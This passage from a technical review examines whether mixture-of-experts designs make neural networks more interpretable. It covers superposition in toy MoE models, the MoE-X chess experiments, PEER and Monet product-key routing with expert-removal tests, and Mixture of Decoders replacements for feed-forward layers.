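$$\sum_{e=1}^{4} \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{5} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{e=1}^{4}\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2$$

which is the total of all the squared weights divided by 20, just as for the dense network. If the router divided 100 features evenly, each expert would have 25 features in five dimensions. The score would be 5, the same as for a dense network with all 100 features in 20 dimensions. Dividing features among experts cannot lower the score by itself. Under even use, a lower score means that the experts together represent fewer features, or represent them more weakly.

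This weakens Chaudhari and colleagues' reason for expecting less superposition. They correctly argue that a feature competes only with the others in its own expert, but that expert also has fewer dimensions. The lower score may instead arise because some features are not represented in the average expert. Uneven use complicates the calculation, since a crowded expert that rarely runs barely affects the score. Even so, features per dimension could drop because the model separates features or because it omits them, and the higher loss makes omission a serious possibility.

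Dividing by $k$ also hides whether the chosen experts represent different features. Five experts that each represent a different feature get the same score as five that all represent the same one, although the first group can restore five features and the second only one. The score measures how crowded each expert is, but for $k > 1$ it is a poor measure of how well the chosen experts complement one another.

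### Whether readability was free

In Chaudhari and colleagues' main comparison, the MoE network had less superposition than a dense network of equal total size, and it made larger errors at every level of feature rarity. This is what one would expect if superposition is useful. The result counts against their conclusion that MoE networks achieve comparable loss with more interpretable representations, and so challenge the idea that interpretability conflicts with capability. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports 3,200 dense toy runs with 1,024 features and 16 to 512 hidden dimensions, in which the feature dimensionalities added up to roughly the number of dimensions. Dense networks of this kind waste very little space, so they are hard for an MoE network with the same space to outperform.

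Comparing networks of equal total size puts an MoE network at a disadvantage, however, because the dense network used 20 dimensions on every input and the MoE networks only four or five. Since experts are meant to save computation, a dense network with about five dimensions would be a fairer comparison. In smaller networks that ran one expert at a time, Chaudhari and colleagues found that adding experts lowered the average loss, though results also varied more between neighbouring settings. Each input still passed through a single expert of the same size, so the improvement required no extra computation apart from the router's. If the added experts also reduced superposition, in the sense of separating features, they might make the network more readable for the same amount of computation, though it would need more storage.

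They also describe an MoE network that avoids superposition without losing accuracy. If each input contains at most $a$ features and each expert has at least $a$ dimensions, one can build a separate expert for every set of $a$ features and route each input to the expert for its set. The reconstruction is then perfect. For 100 features and $a=5$, this takes 75,287,520 experts, and each feature appears in about 3.8 million of them. A single layer with one unit per feature would need 100 units. The construction proves that a solution exists, but selecting whole blocks is badly suited to features that occur in many combinations.

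Chaudhari and colleagues say that their measures don't carry over naturally to larger models, whose true features are unknown, and that networks that predict text may behave differently from ones that reconstruct their input. Herbst and colleagues cite the toy-model result as suggestive and use sparse probes to test whether the trend holds in large language models.

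## Making each expert sparse inside

As a test case, chess falls between toy networks, whose features are known, and language models. A model can learn to predict written records of games, and the rules determine where every piece stands after each move. Yang and colleagues used chess models to test whether width and activation sparsity make neurons easier to interpret. They then designed *MoE-X*, an MoE model in which only a few neurons are active inside each chosen expert, and presented it at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

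### Board positions as ground truth

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, devised the scoring method to grade SAEs. Their model learned from 16 million human chess games, written as strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The strings never describe the board, but the model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes on its residual stream identify where the pieces are with an $F_1$ of 0.98. The probe result matters because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, a low SAE score can also mean that the model doesn't represent the property.

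There are 768 properties of the form "a white knight is on f3", one for each combination of the 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece (six for each colour). Karvonen and colleagues check them once per move, at the full stop just before White plays.

*Coverage* measures how well single units track single properties. A unit counts as on when its activation exceeds some fraction $t$ of its highest observed value, with $t$ ranging from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. For each property $g$, the researcher finds the unit $i$ and threshold with the best $F_1$, then averages over all the properties:

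$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{768}\sum_{g} \max_{i,\,t}\, F_1(i, t;\, g)$$

*Reconstruction* measures how well the units together predict the board. On 1,000 games, the researcher lists every unit that detects a given property with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, the property is predicted to be present whenever any unit on its list is on. The score is the $F_1$ between the predicted and actual boards, averaged over positions.

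A layer can do well on reconstruction and poorly on coverage. Suppose one neuron is on only when White has a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4, and 40% of the positions with a knight on f3 also have that pawn. As a detector for the knight, the neuron has perfect precision but an $F_1$ of only 0.57. If two more neurons respond to other arrangements that include the knight and account for a further 50% of those positions, the three together reach an $F_1$ of 0.95. Karvonen and colleagues give this as the reason their best SAEs scored 0.48 on coverage but 0.85 on reconstruction. Coverage is therefore a more direct test of whether each feature gets its own neuron, because reconstruction can be high even when many neurons each respond to a combination of features, like the "blue square" unit described earlier.

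SAEs fitted to an untrained copy of the model scored only 0.11 and 0.01, so these measures distinguish trained from untrained models, which automated explanation scores sometimes fail to do. Pieces that haven't moved can inflate the scores, because a model can predict their positions from how far the game has progressed. An SAE on the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction with those pieces included and 0.01 without them. Karvonen and colleagues exclude these pieces. Yang and colleagues use the same measures but don't mention excluding them. If they didn't, all their scores are somewhat too high, although comparisons between their models would be less affected.

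### Wider and sparser dense layers

Before using any experts, Yang and colleagues trained eight-layer dense models on chess and scored the hidden neurons of the sixth layer, where reconstruction was highest. They kept 512 components in the residual stream and made the feed-forward layers between two and 16 times as wide. Coverage rose with width and reached 0.53 in the widest model, which has 8,192 neurons per layer. Enlarging the residual stream along with the feed-forward layers also helped, but less than widening the feed-forward layers alone. For comparison, they fitted an SAE with 4,096 entries to the residual stream of a model whose feed-forward layers were four times as wide as that stream, and its coverage was 0.45.

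This result supports the premise about width in a trained transformer, which the toy models could not do. The wide model's advantage over the SAE is less clear, because the wide model had twice as many units to pick the best from, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 8,192 entries score higher than SAEs with 4,096. Yang and colleagues describe the two options as similar in overall size. By a rough count, the wide model has 75 million weights, the narrower one has 25 million and each SAE adds four million, so the two options are similar in size only if every layer gets an SAE.

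Chess should also be a favourable case for width, because the wide layer has more than ten neurons for each of the 768 properties, whereas a language model probably always has more rare features to add. The chess model must also represent other things, such as threats and the format of the transcript. Still, an average best $F_1$ of 0.53 is far below what one clean neuron per property would give, even though a linear probe on a similar model can recover nearly all of the properties.

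Yang and colleagues varied activation sparsity by replacing GELU with ReLU or by keeping only the largest activations and setting the rest to zero. They also tried penalizing activations, but the penalty barely reduced the number of non-zero neurons and was hard to tune. Sparser layers usually had higher coverage, and the gain was larger in larger models. But the sparsest settings were not always the best, and they found the right level hard to identify. If many properties hold on the same board, a layer with too few active neurons has to either drop some properties or use neurons for combinations of them.

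### ReLU inside the experts

Routing alone leaves the chosen experts almost fully active. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026), which focuses on speed, estimates that reaching about 2% active neurons through routing alone would take roughly 50 times as many experts. That many experts would also make collapse and uneven loads harder to prevent.

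MoE-X therefore uses ReLU in its experts. In a model that sends each token to two of eight experts, about 4,091 of the 4,096 neurons in the two chosen experts are non-zero on a typical token when the experts use GELU. With ReLU and an ordinary router, the number is about 313, and adding the new router described below reduces it to about 166.

Part of that gap arises because the count includes GELU's small negative values, which don't affect coverage or reconstruction. At a threshold of zero, GELU and ReLU neurons are both on exactly when their inputs are positive. A fairer count would therefore include only GELU neurons with positive inputs, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

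Besides rounding small values to zero, ReLU evidently pushes most inputs below zero during training. If inputs were positive half the time, about 2,048 neurons would be active, far more than 313. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports something similar for a dense 1.5-billion-parameter language model, where 94.8% of activations are zero with ReLU and 0.0002% with SiLU. A model trained with SiLU and then fine-tuned with ReLU reached 79.9%, so much of the sparsity can appear late, though that model's performance was not competitive.

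### A router that looks for sparse experts

Yang and colleagues wanted a router that chooses the experts with the fewest active neurons, whereas an ordinary router learns to choose experts that improve prediction. Counting the active neurons exactly would mean running every expert on every token, so they estimated the number from the experts' weights.

Consider an expert with $D$ neurons. Neuron $m$ receives the input

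$$h_m = \sum_i w_{mi}\,x_i$$

and is active when $h_m$ is positive. The estimate treats the $D$ weights that multiply the same component $x_i$ as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. For a given token, the $x_i$ are fixed, so $h_m$ is a sum of independent normal variables and is itself normal. Its mean and variance are

$$\mu_h = \sum_i \mu_i x_i, \qquad \sigma_h^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 x_i^2$$

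The probability that a neuron is active is then

$$p = P(h_m > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_h}{\sigma_h}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The expert should have about $Dp$ active neurons. If $\mu_h$ lies 1.75 standard deviations below zero, $p$ is 0.04, and an expert with 2,048 neurons should have about 82 active. Two such experts would have 164, close to the number in the trained model.

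The router's score for an expert is

$$s = -\,\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mu_h}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_h}\right) = 1 - 2p$$

where erf is the error function, a rescaled form of $\Phi$. The layer runs the two experts with the highest scores and turns the scores into gate weights with a softmax, as usual. When all experts are sparse, the gate weights are nearly equal. Experts with 4% and 8% of their neurons active have scores of 0.92 and 0.84, which give weights of 0.52 and 0.48. The router therefore hardly rescales the neurons, which removes one of the complications of reading a routed layer as a single wide one.

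This router has no weights of its own. The means and variances come from the experts' input matrices, and the model needs to compute them only once per batch. Each token then requires two dot products per expert, however many neurons the expert has. Because the scores depend on the expert weights, training the router also changes the experts. If giving an expert more weight on certain tokens would reduce the prediction error, the gradient lowers the estimated $p$ for those tokens, and the expert becomes sparser on them.

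The weights in a trained network are unlikely to be independent normal draws, especially if neurons have specialised, but the estimate still worked well. Over 5,000 sentences, the scores had a correlation stronger than −0.95 with the actual number of active neurons, whereas an ordinary router's scores were often a poor guide to sparsity. The formula that Yang and colleagues print for the implementation divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation. This may be only a misprint, but dividing by the variance could change the ranking. For example, an expert with $\mu_h = -1$ and $\sigma_h = 0.5$ has 2.3% of its neurons active, and one with $\mu_h = -0.3$ and $\sigma_h = 0.2$ has 6.7%. Dividing by the variance gives −4 and −7.5, so the router would select the less sparse expert.

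The selection rule is odd because it favors experts with a low $\mu_h$, the average input to the expert's neurons, whereas Liu and colleagues used the same quantity to choose the blocks with the *highest* average. An expert can have few active neurons because a few of them match the token precisely or because it has nothing relevant to contribute. The estimate cannot distinguish between these cases, so training on prediction error has to ensure that the sparse expert is also useful.

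### What each change contributed

Yang and colleagues compared MoE-X with dense models and with a standard MoE model that also ran two of its eight experts per token. They report one result per design and don't report variation between training runs.

| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
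| Dense, GEGLU | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| MoE, GELU, ordinary router | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE, GELU, sparsity router | – | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| MoE, ReLU, ordinary router | – | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (ReLU, sparsity router) | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Ordinary routing accounts for 0.068 of the 0.072 gain in coverage over the GELU dense model, and for just over half the gain in reconstruction. Switching the experts to ReLU adds another 0.095 to reconstruction, and the sparsity router adds only 0.011. The sparsity router is the most original part of the design, but its contribution is small enough that another training run might reverse it. It lowered coverage when the experts used GELU. In the ReLU experts, it cut the number of active neurons from 313 to 166 but had little effect on either score, so sparsity inside the experts seems to matter much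 less beyond a certain point.

ReLU helped only when combined with routing. In the dense model it lowered both reconstruction and coverage, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that sparser dense layers usually have higher coverage. In the MoE models it raised reconstruction substantially but barely changed coverage. One would expect this if ReLU produced more neurons that respond to specific combinations of pieces. Such neurons help recover the board, but the result gives little support to the claim that sparsity inside experts gives each property its own neuron.

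SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons more readable, did worse than ordinary GELU on both measures. GEGLU, a gated layer like SwiGLU with GELU in place of Swish, also did worse, although it had the lowest loss in the table. Current MoE models may have the same problem, since their experts typically use SwiGLU. The scoring method may partly explain GEGLU's result, because a gated neuron can take large negative values and the thresholds count only positive ones. If a neuron represented one property with positive values and another with negative values, the method would miss the second.

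### Extra training and extra neurons

Yang and colleagues trained MoE-X by *upcycling*, which copies the feed-forward layers of a trained dense model into the experts and then continues training, rather than starting from random weights. They did this because each expert in a 2-of-8 model trains on only a quarter of the tokens, and coverage in their dense models kept rising even after the loss had levelled off. Comparing undertrained experts with a fully trained dense layer would therefore be unfair.

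Extra training also helps the dense model. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues continued training it for the same number of steps, and its scores rose to 0.377 for coverage and 0.674 for reconstruction. Against this fairer baseline, MoE-X's advantage shrinks from 0.072 to 0.051 in coverage and from 0.232 to 0.166 in reconstruction. MoE-X trained from scratch scored 0.398 for coverage and 0.657 for reconstruction, so its reconstruction was slightly worse than the dense model's after extra training.

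The large gain in reconstruction therefore depends on upcycling. This may be because every expert begins with a copy of the same neurons. If a dense neuron roughly tracks a knight on f3, its eight copies can become precise for different kinds of position, and the reconstruction score combines them. Yang and colleagues don't test this explanation or say whether they upcycled the ordinary MoE model. If they trained it from scratch, it did better on both measures than MoE-X did from scratch, and MoE-X's advantage would come from its starting weights.

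Some details of the dense baseline are also unclear. The main text gives it 4,096 neurons per layer, to match the two active experts, but the appendix that repeats its scores describes a model with 2,048. If the smaller number is right, MoE-X used twice as many neurons per token as the baseline. The paper also gives the number of training steps as 60,000 in one place and 600,000 in another.

MoE-X also has more neurons to search, 16,384 in all, which can improve its results on both measures. The size of this benefit depends on how the router assigns the full stops where Karvonen and colleagues record activations. If all the full stops went to the same two experts, only 4,096 neurons would be candidates. If the router spread them evenly regardless of the board, all 16,384 would be candidates, but each expert would receive only a quarter of the positions with a given property. Even a neuron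 with no false positives could then have a recall of at most 0.25 and an $F_1$ of at most 0.40. The coverage of 0.428 suggests that the actual routing is between these extremes or close to the first. Routing can therefore lower a neuron's score as well as enlarge the pool, and scoring an equal number of randomly chosen neurons from each model would not remove the effect on individual scores.

The dense width experiment is another reason to doubt that the total number of neurons explains the scores. The widest dense model reached a coverage of 0.53 with 8,192 neurons, while MoE-X reached 0.428 with twice as many. The dense model ran all its neurons on every token, so it used about twice as much computation in its feed-forward layers, but it had only about half as many weights. Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X outperformed dense models with the same number of active parameters across several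 sizes, especially on reconstruction. The case for MoE-X is therefore that it is more readable for a given amount of computation, and a wide dense layer might be better when memory is the limit.

They also report that MoE-X beats an SAE applied to a dense model of the same total size. However, the 2-of-8 MoE-X model's coverage is below the 0.45 they measured for their SAE, and both its scores are slightly below the 0.48 and 0.85 of Karvonen and colleagues' best SAEs. MoE-X's clearer advantage is that its neurons are part of the model's own computation. Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction preserved about 96% of the chess model's performance, so the reconstruction left out something the model used.

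### From chess to text

Yang and colleagues then trained language models on a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and measured perplexity on four other datasets.

| Model | Active parameters | OpenWebText | LAMBADA | WikiText-103 | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124M | 22.83 | 32.71 | 49.89 | 44.36 |
| GPT-2 small with SAE | – | 31.60 | 38.21 | 55.33 | 49.16 |
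| Ordinary MoE, small | 180M | 18.36 | 27.63 | 45.22 | 38.90 |
| MoE-X, small | 180M | 19.42 | 28.11 | 43.80 | 42.58 |
| GPT-2 medium | 354M | 17.19 | 24.31 | 37.87 | 35.70 |
| Ordinary MoE, medium | 555M | 15.43 | 20.82 | 35.41 | 34.71 |
| MoE-X, medium | 555M | 14.78 | 21.34 | 35.01 | 35.16 |

MoE-X has lower perplexity than GPT-2 on every dataset, but it uses 45% more active parameters in the small version and 57% more in the medium one, so these results don't show that it predicts better for the same computation. In the fairer comparison with the ordinary MoE model, the small MoE-X is worse on three of the four datasets, and the medium MoE-X is better on two and worse on two. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that strong sparsity constraints can complicate training and limit what a model can express. Any such drawbacks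 were modest at these sizes.

The researchers measured interpretability with detection scoring. Llama 3.1 70B wrote each description from 20 passages and tested it on 200 others, half of which activated the neuron. The researchers avoided two problems with other scores by selecting 1,000 neurons at random instead of using the best ones, and by drawing ten activating passages from each tenth of a neuron's activation range, so that the descriptions had to fit weak activations too.

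By this measure, the small MoE-X roughly matched an SAE on GPT-2 small. The medium MoE-X did better than that SAE, but model size could explain the difference because the SAE came from a small model. The comparisons also score different kinds of units, SAE features from the residual stream and hidden neurons in MoE-X. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the scores held up when descriptions were swapped between neurons. When Mankash and colleagues applied this control to output coordinates, a standard MoE model's apparent lead disappeared.

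The published examples include neurons for hyphenated words, currency symbols before numbers, ellipses, hashtags, numeric dates and words in capitals. Nearly all are patterns one can recognise from the characters alone. Heap and colleagues found with SAEs that an untrained network can produce easily described features of this kind, and Yang and colleagues did not score an untrained MoE-X for comparison. The examples show that some neurons have simple descriptions, but little about how the model represents meaning.

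### Evidence since publication

No independent group appears to have retrained MoE-X or repeated its chess comparison. Mankash and colleagues cite it as related work, but they trained only dense models, a standard MoE and their own design, which adds no constraint on the neurons inside an expert. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* examines how few neurons current experts need, using models such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but its purpose is to make the models run faster.

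The closest independent evidence comes from Herbst and colleagues, who compared the neurons of existing MoE and dense language models. Their comparison is relevant to ordinary routing, which produced almost all the coverage gain in the chess models. The language models they compared were not built with ReLU experts or a sparsity router, so the only evidence for the additional gain in reconstruction is still the original experiments.

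## Layers of very many, very small experts

MoE-X has large experts in which most neurons are inactive. Shrinking the experts is another way to have few active neurons. In the limit, each expert is a single neuron, so choosing an expert means choosing a neuron, and routing sparsity and activation sparsity become almost the same. Liu and colleagues thought this limit impractical, partly because an ordinary router would need so much computation. *Product-key retrieval*, which Lample and colleagues devised in 2019 for layers that look up stored vectors, avoids most of that computation. Two later designs, PEER and Monet, use it to choose among hundreds of thousands of experts.

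### Finding a few neurons among a million

An ordinary router compares the token with a separate key for every expert. With product keys, each expert's key consists of two half-keys, one from each of two short lists. Two lists of 512 half-keys make 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs, enough to give every expert its own pair. The router turns the token's vector into a query, splits the query in half, and compares each half with one list. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the results for the two half-keys, the score of expert $(i,j)$ is

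$$s_{ij} = a_i + b_j$$

This takes 1,024 half-length comparisons instead of 262,144 full-length ones, or 512 times less work.

The router can also find the best $k$ experts without adding up every pair. Suppose $k=2$, the best values in the first list are 5, 3 and 1, and the best in the second are 4, 3.5 and 0. The top two from each list form four pairs, which score 9, 8.5, 7 and 6.5, and the router picks the first two. It cannot miss a better expert. For example, any pair that uses the 1 scores less than the two pairs that replace the 1 with the 5 or the 3.

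Xu Owen He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, applied this to experts of one neuron each and called the layer PEER. Each of its eight heads uses its own query to select 16 experts from a shared pool of 1,048,576. The layer in effect assembles a feed-forward network of at most 128 neurons for each token.

At this ratio, the average expert runs on one token in 8,192. A neuron for a rare feature has to be inactive on most tokens, and this router provides almost all of that inactivity, unlike one that picks two of eight experts. It may even leave experts inactive too often. If a feature is present on one token in 1,000, about eight average experts would have to divide it between them. The router can also skip a neuron whose own weights match the token well, as it can with larger blocks.

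PEER was designed for efficiency. In He's experiments, it replaced only the model's middle feed-forward layer. At the larger of two training budgets, perplexity on web text was 16.45, compared with 17.12 for an MoE layer of 128 full-sized experts and 18.31 for a dense model. Enlarging the pool from about 16,000 experts to a million, with the same number active, lowered perplexity from 23.47 to 20.64, and the router used nearly all of the million. These results support very fine routing for predicting text, but the experiments did not test what the neurons mean.

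Later work has kept the single-neuron expert. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, also selects a tiny fraction of many neurons. Ternovtsii (2026) calls such experts "monosemantic by construction". This can be true only in the narrow sense that a single-neuron expert reads one direction and writes one direction. Every neuron in a dense layer does the same, however many meanings it has. The expert's form limits what it can compute but doesn't determine how many features activate it.

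### 262,144 experts from 8,192 neurons

PEER stores every expert separately. With 2,048 stream components, a million experts need 4.3 billion weights per layer, or about 103 billion in a model with 24 layers. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building experts from shared pieces, which allows 262,144 experts in every layer.

In their 1.4-billion-parameter model, the *horizontal* version has 512 bottom pieces and 512 top pieces per layer. A bottom piece $U_i$ holds the input weights of 16 neurons, and a top piece $V_j$ holds output weights for 16 neurons. Any bottom piece can pair with any top piece, and each pairing counts as an expert:

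$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + b'_j$$

The function $\sigma$ is the square of ReLU. The pieces contain about 34 million weights, whereas storing 262,144 separate experts of this size would take 17 billion weights.

The *vertical* version splits each expert into left and right pieces, so expert $(i,j)$ takes eight neurons from left piece $i$ and eight from right piece $j$. All 16 neurons contribute to the whole output, but the left piece holds the weights for the first half of the output coordinates and the right piece holds those for the second half.

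In both versions, the layer has only 512 × 16 = 8,192 hidden neurons, or four per stream dimension, which is the usual width of a dense layer. Despite its many experts, Monet therefore does not test the premise that extra width separates features. It also saves no computation, because the layer computes all 8,192 neurons for every token and applies the sparse routing weights afterwards. It works this way because conventional methods of distributing experts across hardware become impractical with so many of them. By Park and colleagues' count, the model used about 8% more computation than a dense model of similar size.

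The horizontal version also mixes neurons before the top pieces read them. Leaving out the offsets, one head of the router produces

$$y = \sum_j g'_j\, V_j \Big(\sum_i g_i\,\sigma(U_i x)\Big)$$

where $g_i$ and $g'_j$ are the weights of the chosen pieces. The inner sum is a single list of 16 numbers. If the head chooses two bottom pieces, the third neuron of one adds to the third neuron of the other, and no top piece can tell them apart. To limit this, Park and colleagues add a training term that rewards concentrating the weight on one piece in each list. At the setting they chose, the largest weight still averaged only about 0.5, so the leading expert in a head typically had something like a quarter of that head's total.

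Both the vertical and horizontal models scored slightly lower at all three sizes than dense models that had slightly fewer parameters and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. On eight benchmarks, the dense models averaged 46.3%, 48.4% and 52.0%, the vertical models 45.3%, 47.8% and 51.1%, and the horizontal models 44.6%, 46.3% and 50.3%. With five worked examples in each prompt, the largest vertical model's deficit grew to 1.7 points. By comparison, replacing Gemma 2 2B's feed-forward outputs with SAE reconstructions lowered its average from 57.1% to 47.3%.

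### What the chosen experts respond to

To show that experts are monosemantic, Park and colleagues list the tokens on which an expert gets its highest routing weights. One expert responds to the names of US states, in full or abbreviated. Another responds to "Bay" at the start of "Bayesian", and they contrast it with an expert for geographical names such as "Bay Area". In a model trained on code, one expert responds to strings in several programming languages.

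The lists only partly match their labels. Of the ten strongest tokens for the "Bay Areas" expert, three are "Bay" and seven are "Water", in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority". Their common theme might be local public bodies, which is not what the label describes. The chemistry expert also responds to "Formula F1 and Formula F2" in an article about red algae, where the letters and digits resemble a compound.

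An instruction-tuned Monet also generated descriptions of its own experts from the average embedding of the tokens that activated them. The tokens that most strongly activate one expert all come from the word "cartilage", but its published descriptions mention membranes and tissues and never cartilage. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated these descriptions only qualitatively and leave a quantitative test for later.

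All of this evidence concerns high routing weights, so, like the ratings of SoLU neurons, it could miss unrelated meanings at lower weights. The numbering is also slightly misleading. The model reuses each routing decision in four layers, so "Expert 73,329" refers to four different small networks. A list of tokens describes when the router selects those networks, but not what any of them computes.

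### Switching experts off

Removal experiments test whether the experts affect the model's behaviour. Park and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, divided into 14 subject areas. They assigned an expert to an area if its routing weight there was at least twice as high as in any other area, then switched off all the experts for that area. Removing the biology experts lowered the biology score by 4.7 points, and removing the chemistry experts lowered the chemistry score by 5.5, but removing the law experts lowered the law score by only 0.8. On average across the 14 removals, scores fell by about 2.7 points in the target area and about 0.2 in the other areas.

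These losses look small partly because the model's score was already close to chance. It answered about 35% of the questions correctly, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so a 2.7-point loss is roughly a quarter of its advantage over chance. Small samples also add noise. Engineering has 145 questions, so its 4.1-point drop amounts to six answers.

Switching off a dense model's neurons for one area damaged the other areas more than switching off Monet's experts did. But the same selection rule picked about 6% of the dense model's neurons per area and 2.2% of Monet's experts, so some of the extra damage may come from removing more of the model. In OLMoE, an ordinary MoE model, no expert met the rule for any area.

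The result was much stronger for programming languages. Park and colleagues took the version of Monet trained on code and measured the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts.

| Experts removed | Change in that language (points) | Average change in the other five (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |
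| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |

Without its Python experts, the model completed a Python string-length function with a C-style main function. JavaScript performance fell the least, even though Park and colleagues removed three times as many experts for it as for Python, so the effect did not simply depend on the number of experts removed.

To reduce toxicity, they removed experts whose routing weights correlated with the toxicity of the text. The model wrote 25 continuations for each of a set of difficult prompts. Before any experts were removed, 92.6% of the toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Removing 4.1% of the experts reduced this to 76.8% without changing the average benchmark score. Removing 14.4% reduced it to 56.4% but lowered the benchmark average from 47.8% to 46.7%.

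The code experiment is good evidence that routing separates some kinds of text and that the separation affects what the model does. But this evidence is about large groups of experts. Removing biology meant switching off 39,551 addresses. An expert that responded to enzymes, bird migration and kidney disease would count as a biology expert under the selection rule, and removing it would lower the biology score even though it has three meanings. Switching off an expert also leaves its two pieces in use in hundreds of other pairings.

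### The same designs on chess

Yang and colleagues included both designs in their chess comparison, with matched active parameters and the same coverage and reconstruction scores.

| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
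| Ordinary MoE, 2 of 8 | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |

All three fine-grained models scored below the dense one on both measures. They predicted moves about equally well, so the lower scores don't just reflect a failure to learn the game. The ordinary MoE, with eight large experts, scored higher than all three. If finer routing by itself gave neurons cleaner meanings, the fine-grained models should have scored highest.

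Yang and colleagues hypothesise that product keys are responsible because they tie the experts' scores together. The formula $s_{ij} = a_i + b_j$ shows how. For any four experts that share two half-keys from each list,

$$s_{11} + s_{22} = s_{12} + s_{21}$$

If experts (1,1) and (2,2) score 9 and 7, the scores of (1,2) and (2,1) also add up to 16, so at least one of them is 8 or more. A PEER head therefore cannot select both (1,1) and (2,2) without also selecting (1,2) or (2,1), unless there is a tie. Monet selects pieces from each list separately, so all four pairings become active. If (1,1) tracked a knight on f3 and (2,2) a pawn on e4, a board with both would activate at least one expert unrelated to either.

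This constraint is real, but nobody has shown that it caused the low scores. Yang and colleagues conjecture that it did, but they report no direct test, which would give every expert an independent key and leave the rest of the layer unchanged. Using several heads loosens the constraint because each head can select different experts independently. In PEER, the output of an unnecessarily selected expert can also stay near zero if the expert's input weights don't match the token.

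The comparison may also have scored the wrong unit in Monet. Yang and colleagues examine hidden neurons multiplied by their routing weights, which assumes that each expert has its own neurons. In Monet, every hidden neuron belongs to 512 experts, and Park and colleagues claim monosemanticity for the experts. Each expert is a pairing of two pieces, and the pairing could have a clear meaning even if neither piece did. Another possible explanation is that Monet lacks the extra width that raised coverage in the dense chess models.

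Neither point applies to PEER, because each of its experts is a single neuron. PEER may have done poorly because the positions with each property are divided among dozens of neurons, each of which misses most of them. But it did even worse on reconstruction, which combines such neurons, and that is evidence against this explanation. Neurons that run very rarely may instead have had too little training to become precise, or may run too few times in the test games for the scoring method to identify them reliably.

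The chess result is compatible with the removal experiments because it comes from scoring single neurons against specific properties, whereas the experiments removed thousands of experts that share a broad topic. Together they suggest that fine-grained routing can sort text by subject or language without giving each hidden neuron a single meaning.

### Fitting small experts to a trained layer

PEER and Monet train their experts along with the rest of the language model. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) instead takes a trained model and fits a sparse replacement for one of its dense feed-forward layers, keeping everything else frozen.

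The established tool for this is the *transcoder*, a much wider feed-forward layer in which only the $K$ most active neurons keep their values. It takes the original layer's input and learns to reproduce that layer's output. An SAE on the same layer would reconstruct the output from the output itself, so it would describe the output without modelling how the layer computes it. A *skip transcoder* adds a direct linear connection from input to output.

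A transcoder with $K$ active neurons can write only a combination of $K$ fixed directions, which makes it inaccurate when $K$ is small. Oldfield and colleagues replace the single directions with whole linear maps in a design they call a *Mixture of Decoders*. A hidden layer $z$ of the original width runs in full on every token. A gate picks $K$ of $N$ experts with strengths $a_n$, and each expert maps $z$ to an output with its own matrix $W_n$:

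$$y = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n W_n^{T} z, \qquad W_n = D\,\text{diag}(c_n)$$

The second equation reduces the number of weights to store. All experts share one matrix $D$, and expert $n$ adds only $c_n$, a list of multipliers with one entry per output coordinate. If the shared matrix produces (3, −1) and the expert's multipliers are (2, 0.5), the expert's output is (6, −0.5). For GPT-2, with 21,490 experts, separate matrices would need about 51 billion weights, while the factorised version needs 19 million. If none of an expert's multipliers is zero, $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$, so the expert's output can span as many dimensions as the original layer's.

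Oldfield and colleagues fitted these layers to four language models with up to three billion parameters. At every value of $K$ they tried, inserting a Mixture of Decoders raised the model's prediction error less than a transcoder or skip transcoder of about the same size did. But the experts were no easier to interpret than transcoder neurons. The best single expert predicted properties such as the topic of a news article about as well as the best transcoder neuron, and strengthening one expert steered the generated text about as well as strengthening one neuron.

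A low error does not show that the sparse experts explain most of the computation, because the replacement contains a dense layer as large as the original. If one expert were always active at constant strength with every multiplier equal to 1, the layer could copy the original exactly even if the other experts contributed nothing. The trained layers do develop a shared expert that performs a common transformation on different tokens. The neurons in $z$ are also as dense as before, and an expert's effect depends on all of them, so knowing when an expert is active is not enough to tell what it adds.

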